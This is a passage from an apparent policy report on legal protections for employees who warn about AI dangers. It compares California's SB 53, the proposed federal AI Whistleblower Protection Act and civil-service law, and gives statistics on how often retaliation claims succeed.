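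### Injunctions, fees and a small penalty

SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as federal law. The employee's most useful remedy may be an injunction, a court order that could put her back in her job while the case continues. A civil servant who has just complained to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) depends on OSC to request a stay, but an employee under SB 53 can ask a judge for an injunction herself. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct, so the four late reports could become an issue again.

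A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. The often-cited penalty of up to $10,000 comes from section 1102.5, and SB 53 contains no such penalty. By comparison, a large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case.

An analyst who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be able to claim the $10,000 penalty. The Legislature put the new protections in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, so an employer could argue that the penalty applies only to violations of section 1102.5. The employer could make a similar argument against the 90-day presumption of retaliation. The employee would reply that SB 53 adds its remedies to those under other state laws. LawAI expects employees who win to recover damages as well, and those would deter a large company more than the penalty.

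### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 as S. 1792. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill applies to any employer engaged in commerce, however much computing power it uses, including hospitals and banks that use AI as well as the companies that build it. It protects current and former employees and independent contractors, so a freelancer hired by an AI company to attack its models would have a claim.

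The bill protects reports of an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A failure to respond can qualify even if it is lawful, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for it.

The bill also protects reports of security failures that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An analyst who discovers that hundreds of employees can copy a model's weights could report this without predicting what a thief would do with them. Under SB 53, she would have to connect the weakness to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the company's framework.

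Under the bill, an analyst could report to a supervisor or a colleague with power to address the problem, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not limit the agencies to federal ones. It protects only "lawful" acts, so a company might argue that she lost protection by taking documents she had no right to copy.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, normally within 90 days, under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety statute. The department can order her reinstated before a full hearing if its investigators find reasonable cause. If it has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court, unless she has delayed the case in bad faith. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, or three from when she learned the relevant facts, but these longer limits would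 not excuse a missed deadline for complaining to the department.

The new law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act both take their contributing-factor test from the aviation statute. The Second Circuit's narrow definition of that term in Trevor Murray's case against UBS might therefore apply to claims under the new law in New York. Either side could ask for a jury in federal court.

An employee who wins must get her job back with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Suppose she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years. The bill would double her $600,000 in back pay to $1.2 million. But courts usually subtract what an employee has earned elsewhere. If she had found an equally well-paid job after two months, the doubled award would be only about $100,000. The bill does not mention unvested shares, which could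 be worth much more, so she would have to argue that they belong in her compensation or under "any other appropriate remedy".

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force an analyst into arbitration before she used them. But the bill would not penalize a company for leaving waiver or arbitration clauses in its contracts.

### Comparison with the law for federal employees

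The table compares SB 53 and the federal bill with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects civil servants.

| | Whistleblower Protection Act, as amended | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Bill, not enacted |
| Who has protection | Most federal employees, except in intelligence agencies and policy-making posts | Frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer in commerce |
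| Dangers that break no law | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Danger from a catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| Belief required | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause (good faith to use the internal channel) | Reasonable belief |
| Reports to journalists | Protected, with exceptions for secret information | Not listed | Not listed |
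| Burden of proof | Contributing-factor test | Contributing-factor test | Contributing-factor test |
| Where a claim starts | OSC, or the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) after a removal | State court or an administrative complaint | Labor Department, with court after 180 days |
| Keeping the job during the case | Stay ordered by the MSPB | Court injunction | Possible early reinstatement by the Labor Department |
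| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees | Injunction and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
| Tenure | Comes from separate statutes | None | None |

### A lawful risk that might kill 40 people

Suppose the analyst discovers that a model gives novices expert help in making a toxic gas and releasing it in a theater. She estimates that an attack would kill 40 people. No law forbids releasing the model, and her employer has followed its own rules. She reports the danger on March 3, and her employer fires her for reporting it on March 20.

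If she works for a federal agency that is about to release the model, she has a reasonable claim. Section 2302 sets no minimum number of victims, and 40 deaths would be a severe harm. The dispute would be over whether an attack was likely enough and would come soon enough. She should describe the model's answers to her testers, why a novice could follow them and how soon the public would have access. If the MSPB still found her warning too speculative, she could rely on tenure.

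If she worked at an AI company in San Francisco and 40 deaths were the only harm she had described, SB 53 would not protect her. She might not even be entitled to use the internal channel, because she does not believe the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold.

But the threshold appears to count deaths and serious injuries together. A gas attack that killed 40 people would probably injure many others, and 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. Her estimate is also uncertain. If 40 deaths is her best guess but she sees a one-in-five chance of 60, she can argue that there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50. She is much better protected if her memo gives the full range and mentions injuries than if it gives a single figure for deaths, even though the danger is the same. The threshold also gives analysts a reason to exaggerate, which would make their reports less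 useful to the people who act on them.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it, the analyst would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number of victims. If she told her manager about the gas and he approved the release without any new safeguard, she would have a strong case. If she worked in a New York office, section 740 of the state's Labor Law might already protect her, since it has no minimum either.

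Suppose she had written only that the company had spent too little time testing the model. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect that dissent unless the short testing broke a rule or she could connect it to a particular danger. None of these texts creates tenure, so the company could still dismiss her at will.

### When a company has failed to respond

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the protection for warnings about danger the most important part of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But to be protected under the bill, an employee must report a failure to respond to a danger, whereas the federal employees' statute protects a report of the danger itself.

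The difference could matter most for a first warning. If an analyst discovers the toxic-gas problem on Monday and tells her manager the same afternoon, the company has not had time to respond. Her manager could dismiss her on Tuesday and argue that there was no failure to report on Monday. She might answer that the company had already failed by building the model without a safeguard, but that argument would not work if nobody could have known about the problem.

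The word "appropriately" could also draw a court into a technical dispute. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks nine out of ten dangerous requests. The analyst thinks this is inadequate, while her manager thinks it is enough. Federal employees face a similar difficulty when they allege gross mismanagement and reasonable colleagues disagree. The bill mainly addresses the problem by requiring only that the analyst's belief be reasonable. A jury would decide whether someone in her position could reasonably have thought the filter inadequate, not whether it was.

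Employers can argue for keeping the failure-to-respond requirement, which limits protection to cases where the company has done too little. A safety team reports hazards every day, so a law that protected every report would give most of its members a possible retaliation claim after any dismissal. But the contributing-factor test already deals with much of this problem, because a company that welcomed a report can show that it had no reason to punish the analyst who made it. Congress could protect the first warning by copying the wording that protects federal employees, and leave the test to screen out weak claims.

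### Evaluators who work for someone else

Gitau and colleagues warn that the federal bill could leave out evaluators who test AI companies' models under contract. The bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for her work. If an AI company hires a testing firm and the firm pays the evaluator, the firm is her employer and the AI company probably is not.

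For an analyst at an outside testing firm, the bill protects internal reports to people who work for that firm, so a warning she sends directly to the AI company's head of safety may not be protected. If the AI company cancels the firm's contract because she reported to a regulator, she has no clear claim against the AI company, though she could sue the testing firm if it dismissed her to please its client. An academic who tests a model without pay has no employer under the bill for that work.

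SB 53 gives outside evaluators even less protection. LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect them for making reports or taking part in government investigations, although the companies' frameworks must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

A company could reply that it should be free to choose its testers, and that a testing firm should not keep a contract just because it filed a critical report. Congress could address that concern by forbidding retaliation against the evaluator and her firm while letting the company end a contract for independent reasons. The contributing-factor test could distinguish retaliation from those independent reasons, as it does for employees.

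### Going to the press

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill expressly protects someone who takes a warning to journalists or the public. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for lacking this protection even when danger is imminent. The case of air marshal Robert MacLean shows why the omission matters, since his agency restored the canceled missions only after he went to a reporter.

The case for public disclosure is stronger when officials cannot act on a private report. LawAI argued in early 2026 that California's attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene if no law had been broken, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The federal position has since changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the Trump administration already runs something close to a pre-release approval system, and that its SI Force has told frontier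 developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A private warning to the federal government may therefore be more useful now than when SB 53 took effect.

Safety is also a reason to keep some reports private. If the analyst told a newspaper exactly how to get toxic-gas instructions from a model, she could make an attack more likely. She could withhold the method, but then outsiders might be unable to check her warning. The federal bill partly solves this problem by protecting reports to any member of Congress, who could question the company in public without publishing the dangerous details. A broader law could also protect a careful public warning if the authorities had failed to act or there was no time to wait for them.

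### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 113 copies most of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including its coverage of contractors, Labor Department procedure, double back pay and ban on waivers. The main changes are to what an employee can report.

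The draft limits an "AI violation" to a breach of federal law and drops the separate protection for reports of security weaknesses. It also protects any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct under section 2302(b)(8) and (9), the provisions that protect civil servants. These include disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the analyst who warned about 40 deaths could have a claim without having to show that the company had failed to respond. In this respect section 113 is better for her than S. 1792, although it does not expressly mention dangers to national security.

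Because section 2302 deals with federal employees and agencies, a company might argue that nobody in the private sector can make a disclosure "under" it. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would give the added words almost no effect in a section about employers engaged in commerce. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the sponsors' own account, is narrower than the bill's text. It describes section 113 as protecting reports of a violation of federal AI law and doesn't mention lawful dangers. A court would give more weight to the text, but the summary suggests that the sponsors may not have intended such broad protection.

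Along with these protections, the draft included section 121, which would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempted laws of general application, so section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would have remained enforceable. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions would have, because they concern how companies treat employees but apply only to frontier developers.

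The draft defined development to include deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A company could have argued that a law protecting employees who challenge this decision regulates development. But the draft let states regulate what happens after release. If a court accepted the company's argument, SB 53 could have protected an analyst who warned about a model already in use but not one who warned before release, when a warning could do the most good.

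An analyst who reports danger might still have been better protected under Section 113, even if it meant losing SB 53. Section 113 would have covered more people and smaller dangers, in every state, and unlike the ban on state laws it had no expiry date. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, makes a similar case, describing the draft as raising the leading state anti-retaliation laws to a national standard. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft as a whole within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

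### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists whistleblower protections among the similarities between the June draft and the three states' frameworks. In New York, an analyst can use section 740 however much computing power her employer uses. Since 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has covered reports of a substantial and specific danger. California has the weakest general protection of the three states for reports of dangers that break no law, so its analysts depend most on a law specific to AI.

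On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They left out the whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the organization Canary, describes the omission as odd because the bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. An employee could use this channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it.

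The July bill would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws affected. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not clearly fall into any of those categories, so it might have survived. But SB 53's protection for reporting violations would have lost much of its purpose if companies no longer had to follow California's transparency rules. An employee in California could have relied on section 1102.5 when reporting violations of the new federal rules, but an employee in a state without a similar law might have had no protection.

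### Where the bills stand in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted S. 1792 or H.R. 3460. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but Congress was still working on it in early December. The amendment will protect analysts only if it is in the final version that both houses pass and the president signs.

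S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and H.R. 9925 will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Members can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, so its sponsors would have to introduce section 113 for the first time or add it to another bill.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and the debate over state law has already shifted. Hashim and colleagues describe three new or revised bills on frontier AI: Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. None of them would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a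 ceiling". If that approach prevails, Congress could add federal whistleblower protection without removing the protection SB 53 gives employees in California.

The announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and government oversight, but not whistleblowers. Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) may therefore have to pass it separately or persuade the sponsors of a larger bill to include it. An analyst dismissed before it becomes law would probably have to rely on existing laws, because the bill has no clause applying it to past dismissals and courts generally presume that new laws are not retroactive.

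## How often retaliation claims succeed

Few retaliation claims end in a ruling for the employee, in government or in the private sector. In fiscal year 2025, judges at the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) found retaliation for a protected disclosure in 5 percent of the individual whistleblower appeals in which they reached the merits. From 2018 to 2023, the Labor Department found merit in 1 percent of the complaints it closed under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many more employees settled. (The federal fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, and the agencies' other annual figures follow the same calendar.)

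### Retaliation claims at the MSPB

In 2025, civil servants filed 788 new appeals alleging retaliation, up from 600 a year earlier, according to the MSPB's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026). Of these, 480 were individual right-of-action appeals, in which retaliation is the only issue and the employee must first go to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC). In the other 308, the employee appealed directly against a removal, demotion or long suspension and raised retaliation as a defense.

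Administrative judges closed 605 individual right-of-action appeals that year. They dismissed 159 but allowed the employee to file again, often because the parties needed more time. Of the other 446, judges dismissed 176, employees withdrew 36, and the parties settled 108. The judges decided the remaining 126 on the merits.

The judges considered claims of retaliation for a disclosure in 118 of those 126 appeals and upheld 6. They also upheld 5 of 64 claims of retaliation for other protected activity, such as giving information to an inspector general. Some employees made both kinds of claim, so between 6 and 11 employees won. In the direct appeals, no employee proved retaliation.

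Claims succeeded only slightly more often the year before. The MSPB's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that 3 of 61 disclosure claims succeeded in individual right-of-action appeals and 2 of 45 in direct appeals. The rate was similar for the Department of Veterans Affairs between 2015 and 2019, when judges decided 87 direct appeals with retaliation claims against it and ordered a remedy for retaliation in 6, according to MSPB (2019).

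### Losing at the second step

At the second step of the contributing-factor test, the agency must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, and it usually succeeds. In 2025, 55 employees with individual right-of-action appeals reached this step on a disclosure claim, and the agency won 49 of those cases (89 percent) by showing that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. In 2024, it won 25 of 28 (also 89 percent).

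One explanation is that the strongest claims never reach the MSPB, which hears individual right-of-action appeals only after OSC has had a chance to resolve them. The MSPB says agencies often settle or correct the problem at that stage. Another explanation is that judges accept weaker evidence as "clear and convincing" than Congress intended. The totals fit both explanations. For the analyst with four late reports, they suggest that proving a link between her disclosure and her removal would not be enough to win, and that the outcome could well depend on her agency's records of the late reports.

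Another 28 of the 118 disclosure claims failed because the employee had not made a protected disclosure. In 24 cases the employee could not show that the disclosure had contributed to the agency's action, and in 7 the agency had taken no action that the statute covers.

Employees who lose before a judge may get a second hearing. The full Board ruled on 112 petitions in retaliation cases in fiscal year 2025, all before it lost its quorum in April. It upheld the judge's decision in 62 and sent 29 back for more work. It reversed only 5, and the published totals do not show which side sought the reversals.

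The Federal Circuit affirmed 91 percent of the Board decisions it reviewed on the merits in 2025 and 94 percent in 2024. These rates cover every type of case, including pension disputes, so they are only a rough guide to retaliation claims. The MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) lists three of the court's whistleblower rulings as significant, and the employee lost all three.

In *Biswas v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, the court held that emailing disclosures to the head of the department was not insubordination, even though the employee had gone outside her chain of command. It still let her dismissal stand because the department had enough other evidence that it would have ended her appointment anyway. In *Sadler v. Department of the Army*, the Army's case was stronger because managers had discussed disciplining the employee for insubordination before his protected activity.

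### Do tenured employees do better when the agency must prove its case?

A tenured analyst who appeals her removal does not have to prove the agency's motive. If this is an advantage, employees should win ordinary removal appeals more often than retaliation claims, and they probably do.

The best year for comparing retaliation claims with appeals in general is 2024, before mass dismissals filled the docket of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). The MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2024* (2025) lists 328 appeals, excluding disputes over retirement benefits, that judges decided on the merits. They reversed the agency in 50 and reduced the penalty or otherwise modified the decision in 11, so the employee gained something in 19 percent. Judges upheld retaliation claims in between 5 and 9 percent of the individual right-of-action appeals they decided that year. The gap was narrower in 2025,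 when employees gained something in 64 of 518 appeals outside the retirement cases, or 12 percent.

These figures are imperfect because the Board publishes merits results by agency, not by type of case. The 328 appeals therefore include 47 individual right-of-action appeals and some smaller categories. But most of the appeals (241) concerned poor performance or adverse actions such as removals and long suspensions. Excluding the retaliation appeals would raise the success rate slightly, because employees won so few of them.

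In 2024, agencies settled 35 percent of adverse-action appeals and 42 percent of performance appeals, but only 24 percent of individual right-of-action appeals. An agency that has to prove its charges has more reason to settle. The difference between adverse-action and individual right-of-action appeals disappeared in 2025, when agencies settled about 17 percent of each.

The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the burden of proof. Someone who appeals through OSC may be contesting a reassignment, and OSC has already declined to take up her case. A fairer test would follow employees who challenged a removal and alleged retaliation in the same appeal. In such an appeal, a judge can cancel the removal because the agency failed to prove its charges and still reject the retaliation claim. Some employees who failed to prove retaliation in direct appeals in 2025 may therefore have got their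 jobs back, but the Board's totals do not show how many.

Most probationers, who do not yet have tenure, have no right to make the agency prove anything, so the Board usually cannot hear their appeals. In 2025, judges closed 3,535 appeals by fired probationers. They dismissed 3,498, the other 37 settled, and none led to a decision on the merits. The numbers were unusual that year because the government had fired probationers in large groups, but judges also dismissed 589 of 622 appeals in 2024.

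### What OSC obtains for employees

The Office of Special Counsel settles cases that never appear in the Merit Systems Protection Board's totals. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* records favorable outcomes in 295 cases about prohibited personnel practices, 219 of which involved retaliation for whistleblowing. At most about a twentieth as many employees won individual right-of-action appeals before the Board's judges that year.

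A chief financial officer who had complained to Congress and an inspector general lost their security clearance and then their job, and settled for $600,000. An employee who reported dangers to patients received a payment, restored leave and a new position that suited their career plans. OSC also negotiated 46 disciplinary actions in 2025.

OSC almost never asks the Board to order a remedy. It filed one petition for corrective action from 2021 to 2025. Stays are also rare. In 2025, OSC received 6,572 new complaints about prohibited personnel practices, negotiated 44 stays with agencies, and obtained 8 from the Board.

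OSC obtained favorable outcomes in 295 cases in both 2021 and 2025, but the number of complaints it closed rose from 2,390 to 6,210, so the share with a favorable outcome fell from 12 percent to 5 percent. This drop does not necessarily mean that OSC became much less effective. The mass dismissals of probationers probably account for much of the increase in complaints, and OSC had concluded that those dismissals were not prohibited practices. Neither percentage is a success rate for whistleblowers, because the complaints include every kind of prohibited practice, from nepotism to discrimination.

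### Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation statute

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates private employees' complaints under more than 20 retaliation laws. The two that matter most for AI companies are Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation safety statute whose procedure the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would borrow. The table adds up the outcomes OSHA reported for 2018 to 2023, the latest years with figures for each law.

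| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation statute |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found merit | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) |
| Moved to federal court | 89 (11%) | None |
| Total | 803 | 484 |

About one in five complainants won or settled under each law. That share seems to have fallen under the aviation statute, from 36 of 118 complainants in 2016, according to OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*, to 11 of 66 in 2023. With so few cases, a handful of settlements can change the rate substantially.

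Merit findings have been rare since the beginning of Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those that reached an administrative hearing. The results were a surprise because scholars had praised the Act as one of the strongest whistleblower laws in the world.

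Moberly concluded that officials had read the Act's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them. Many employees lost on legal questions, such as whether the Act covered their employer, before anyone decided why they had been fired. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the Act's sponsors complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the Act to such subsidiaries in 2010.

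Closing it did not bring more merit findings. The closest current comparison to Moberly's 3.6 percent excludes settlements, withdrawals and cases that moved to court. On that basis, OSHA found merit in 9 of 475 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints from 2018 to 2023 (1.9 percent) and 13 of 343 aviation complaints (3.8 percent). Employers may now settle more of the cases they expect to lose, which would lower the merit rate without leaving complainants worse off.

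Some of the dismissals may also be wrong. An audit of investigations from 2008 and 2009 found that about 80 percent lacked at least one essential step (Safety+Health, *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*). Another audit found that the figure was 96 percent in the OSHA region that includes California (Whistleblower Network News, *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*). A dismissal is weak evidence that the employer did nothing wrong if the investigator did not interview the right witnesses.

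OSHA's whistleblower program shrank from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when it opened 3,352 cases, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Labor Department's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of those employees to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over every retaliation law except the one on workplace safety. If Congress passes S. 1792, the first claims under it might therefore go to an office with little experience of its own.

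The MSPB's 5 percent is higher than OSHA's 1 percent, but the published figures do not show whether the civil service system treats whistleblowers better. An OSHA finding, like an OSC finding, comes from an investigator at the start of a case, while an MSPB finding comes from a judge after OSC has already handled the complaint. OSHA also screens out complaints that do not meet the basic requirements before it opens a case, so its total leaves out many weak claims that OSC would count.

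### Time to a decision

OSC closed 89 percent of its personnel-practice complaints within 240 days in 2025, so a civil servant who files there should allow about eight months. If she then goes to the MSPB, the whole process could take about a year, since judges there took 130 days on average to issue a decision in 2024, up from 102 the year before. Appealing a removal directly to the MSPB skips OSC and could save most of that time.

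Her case may well take longer than the average, because the average includes appeals that judges dismissed quickly on procedural grounds. In 2025, when judges received four times the usual number of new appeals, they finished only 56 percent of cases within 120 days. A petition to the full Board adds a wait of unknown length. The Board stopped using average times as a target while it worked through the 3,793 cases that had built up while it lacked a quorum, and it had about 1,037 cases pending at the end of September 2025.

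Private employees wait at least as long for a first answer. OSHA took an average of 279 days to close an investigation in early 2020, up from 238 days in a 2015 audit, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*, which draws on the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020). In an audit of the region that includes California, 88 percent of the investigations reviewed missed their legal deadline, by an average of 634 days.

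An employee who loses at this stage can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge and then appeal within the department, so a case can last much longer than 279 days. Sarbanes-Oxley lets her move to federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days, and S. 1792 would do the same. If investigations still take as long as they did in 2020, many analysts could go to court before OSHA had finished. Court cases can also be slow, as Trevor Murray's case against UBS shows.

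### One hundred claims and four success rates

For every 100 individual right-of-action appeals that ended in 2025, judges dismissed about 40, employees withdrew 8, and 24 settled. Judges decided the other 28 on the merits, and employees won 2 of those. These figures exclude appeals that judges dismissed with permission to refile.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings for the employee, out of all claims | 2 of 100 | 2% |
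| Rulings for the employee, out of claims decided on the merits | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Rulings and settlements, out of all claims | 26 of 100 | 26% |
| Rulings and settlements, leaving out dismissals and withdrawals | 26 of 52 | 50% |

Only 2 percent of whistleblowers win, but half of those whose claims get past the preliminary objections win or settle. For an analyst deciding whether to file, 26 percent is probably the most useful starting point, because she cares about getting either a settlement or a win and does not yet know whether a judge will dismiss her claim. If a lawyer tells her that the statute plainly covers her, she can expect better odds.

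Even the 26 percent figure treats all settlements alike, though one might restore an employee to her job while another pays her only a few weeks' salary. Agencies may also fail to do what they agreed. GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2025) found that the Department of Veterans Affairs did not make sure it carried out its settlements with whistleblowers correctly.

Not all of the 40 dismissals were findings that the agency behaved properly. In the actual 2025 figures, about a quarter of dismissals involved employees who had not complained to OSC first and could still do so, then refile. Others fell outside the Board's jurisdiction. Because some dismissed claims can be refiled, the same dispute can be counted twice.

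Recording errors also affect the reported rates. GAO found errors in the MSPB's data for 2011 to 2015 that had inflated the number of whistleblower appeals closed, and the Board did not issue new guidance on coding these appeals until 2022. GAO also found that whistleblowers had received a favorable outcome in 21 percent of the complaints OSHA closed in 2007, nearly all through settlements, but that the true share might be about 19 percent because of recording errors.

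### Claims that nobody files

A law that deters retaliation can lower the success rate of claims brought under it. Suppose 100 analysts lose their jobs after giving a warning, all of them file retaliation claims, and 40 have strong evidence. If half of those 40 win and the other 60 lose, the success rate is 20 percent. Now suppose a stronger law deters employers from retaliating in 30 of the 40 strong cases. Those 30 analysts keep their jobs and have no claim to file. Of the 70 who still lose their jobs, 5 win, so the success rate falls to about 7 percent.

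If a bad law leads employees to expect to lose, those with the most at stake may keep quiet or take another job, including some with excellent evidence. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who founded the National Whistleblower Center, argued in Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has 'growing staffing concerns' amid record caseload* that people will not come forward if they know that friends who went to the Office of Special Counsel got no relief. He took the record number of complaints in 2024 as a sign of growing trust in the office.

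Weak claims also lower the success rate. Filing with OSC is easy, and an employee facing dismissal for poor work has an incentive to describe an old complaint as a protected disclosure. OSC spent an average of $3,078, including overheads, on each personnel-practice case it resolved in 2025, which suggests that it reviewed many of them fairly briefly. But the totals don't show how many of the failed claims were weak.

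### Missing data on SB 53

No dataset yet shows how many employees have claimed retaliation under SB 53, how their claims ended or how long they took. The law has been in force for only eleven months, so even a claim filed in its first weeks could easily still be undecided. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of what employees report about dangers and violations, but it doesn't have to include what happened to their jobs afterward.

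Later figures may be incomplete too. A claim under SB 53 can go to a state court, and no federal agency would count it the way OSHA counts Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. If an AI company settles with an analyst before she files, there will be no public record of the claim. These companies can afford to settle, and they have good reason to keep a dispute about a dangerous model out of court.

The early history of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that researchers should record why each claim was dismissed as well as its outcome. The first SB 53 claims could fail because a judge decides that the analyst was not a "covered employee", or that the danger she described fell short of the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. Researchers could learn a good deal about the law's scope from such rulings, but not whether companies retaliate. There may also be very few claims to study, because few people are covered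 employees. If three of them sued in a year, a single verdict would change the success rate by 33 percentage points.

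## Whether job security makes people speak up: natural experiments and surveys

Claims data cover only employees who spoke up, suffered for it and filed a case, so they leave out everyone who noticed a problem and kept quiet. Economists have tried to detect that silence by studying what happens when losing a job becomes less costly or when courts limit employers' power to dismiss. In the main studies, employees then complained more or workplaces became safer. But none of these studies tested civil service tenure, and surveys of federal employees suggest that fear of dismissal is only one reason for silence, and often not the main one.

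### The expected cost of objecting

The standard prediction is that an employee will speak up if the good she expects to do is worth more to her than the harm she expects to suffer. The expected harm is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Tenure lowers the chance of dismissal, while savings or a strong job market make dismissal less harmful.

Suppose a tenured federal analyst earns $150,000 a year, would need a year to find another job, and thinks an objection carries a 2 percent chance of dismissal. Her expected cost of objecting is 2 percent of $150,000, or $3,000. An at-will analyst at an AI company earns $300,000 a year and holds the $1.25 million in unvested shares from the earlier example. She could find new work in two months, so dismissal would cost her $50,000 in pay plus the shares, or $1.3 million. If she thinks an objection carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal,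 her expected cost is $130,000, about 43 times the federal analyst's.

| | Chance of dismissal | Loss if dismissed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured federal analyst | 2% | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| At-will AI analyst | 10% | $1.3 million | $130,000 |
| The same AI analyst with tenure | 2% | $1.3 million | $26,000 |
| The same AI analyst, at will, who keeps her shares if dismissed | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |

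The percentages are guesses, but on these figures a company would reduce the expected cost of objecting more by letting dismissed analysts keep their unvested shares than by giving them tenure. This holds for anyone in her position with more than $200,000 in unvested shares. Tenure would reduce the cost more for an analyst with less.

Each analyst also weighs what an objection might achieve. If both see a one-in-five chance that objecting will change the decision, the civil servant will object if stopping the release is worth at least $15,000 to her, while the AI analyst will object only if it is worth at least $650,000. Few people would put their conscience in dollars, but the AI analyst needs much stronger convictions to object. Some people have them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked his equity to stay free to criticize the company.

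Compensation under whistleblower law would offset only part of the AI analyst's expected cost. Suppose she has made a protected disclosure and has a 26 percent chance of a favorable ruling or settlement, the rate for individual appeals to the MSPB in 2025. Even if a favorable outcome covered her entire loss, her expected cost would fall only from $130,000 to about $96,000. The law could help more by deterring her manager from dismissing her. If she has only expressed dissent, the law neither compensates her nor deters her manager.

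### Tenure as a reason to become an expert

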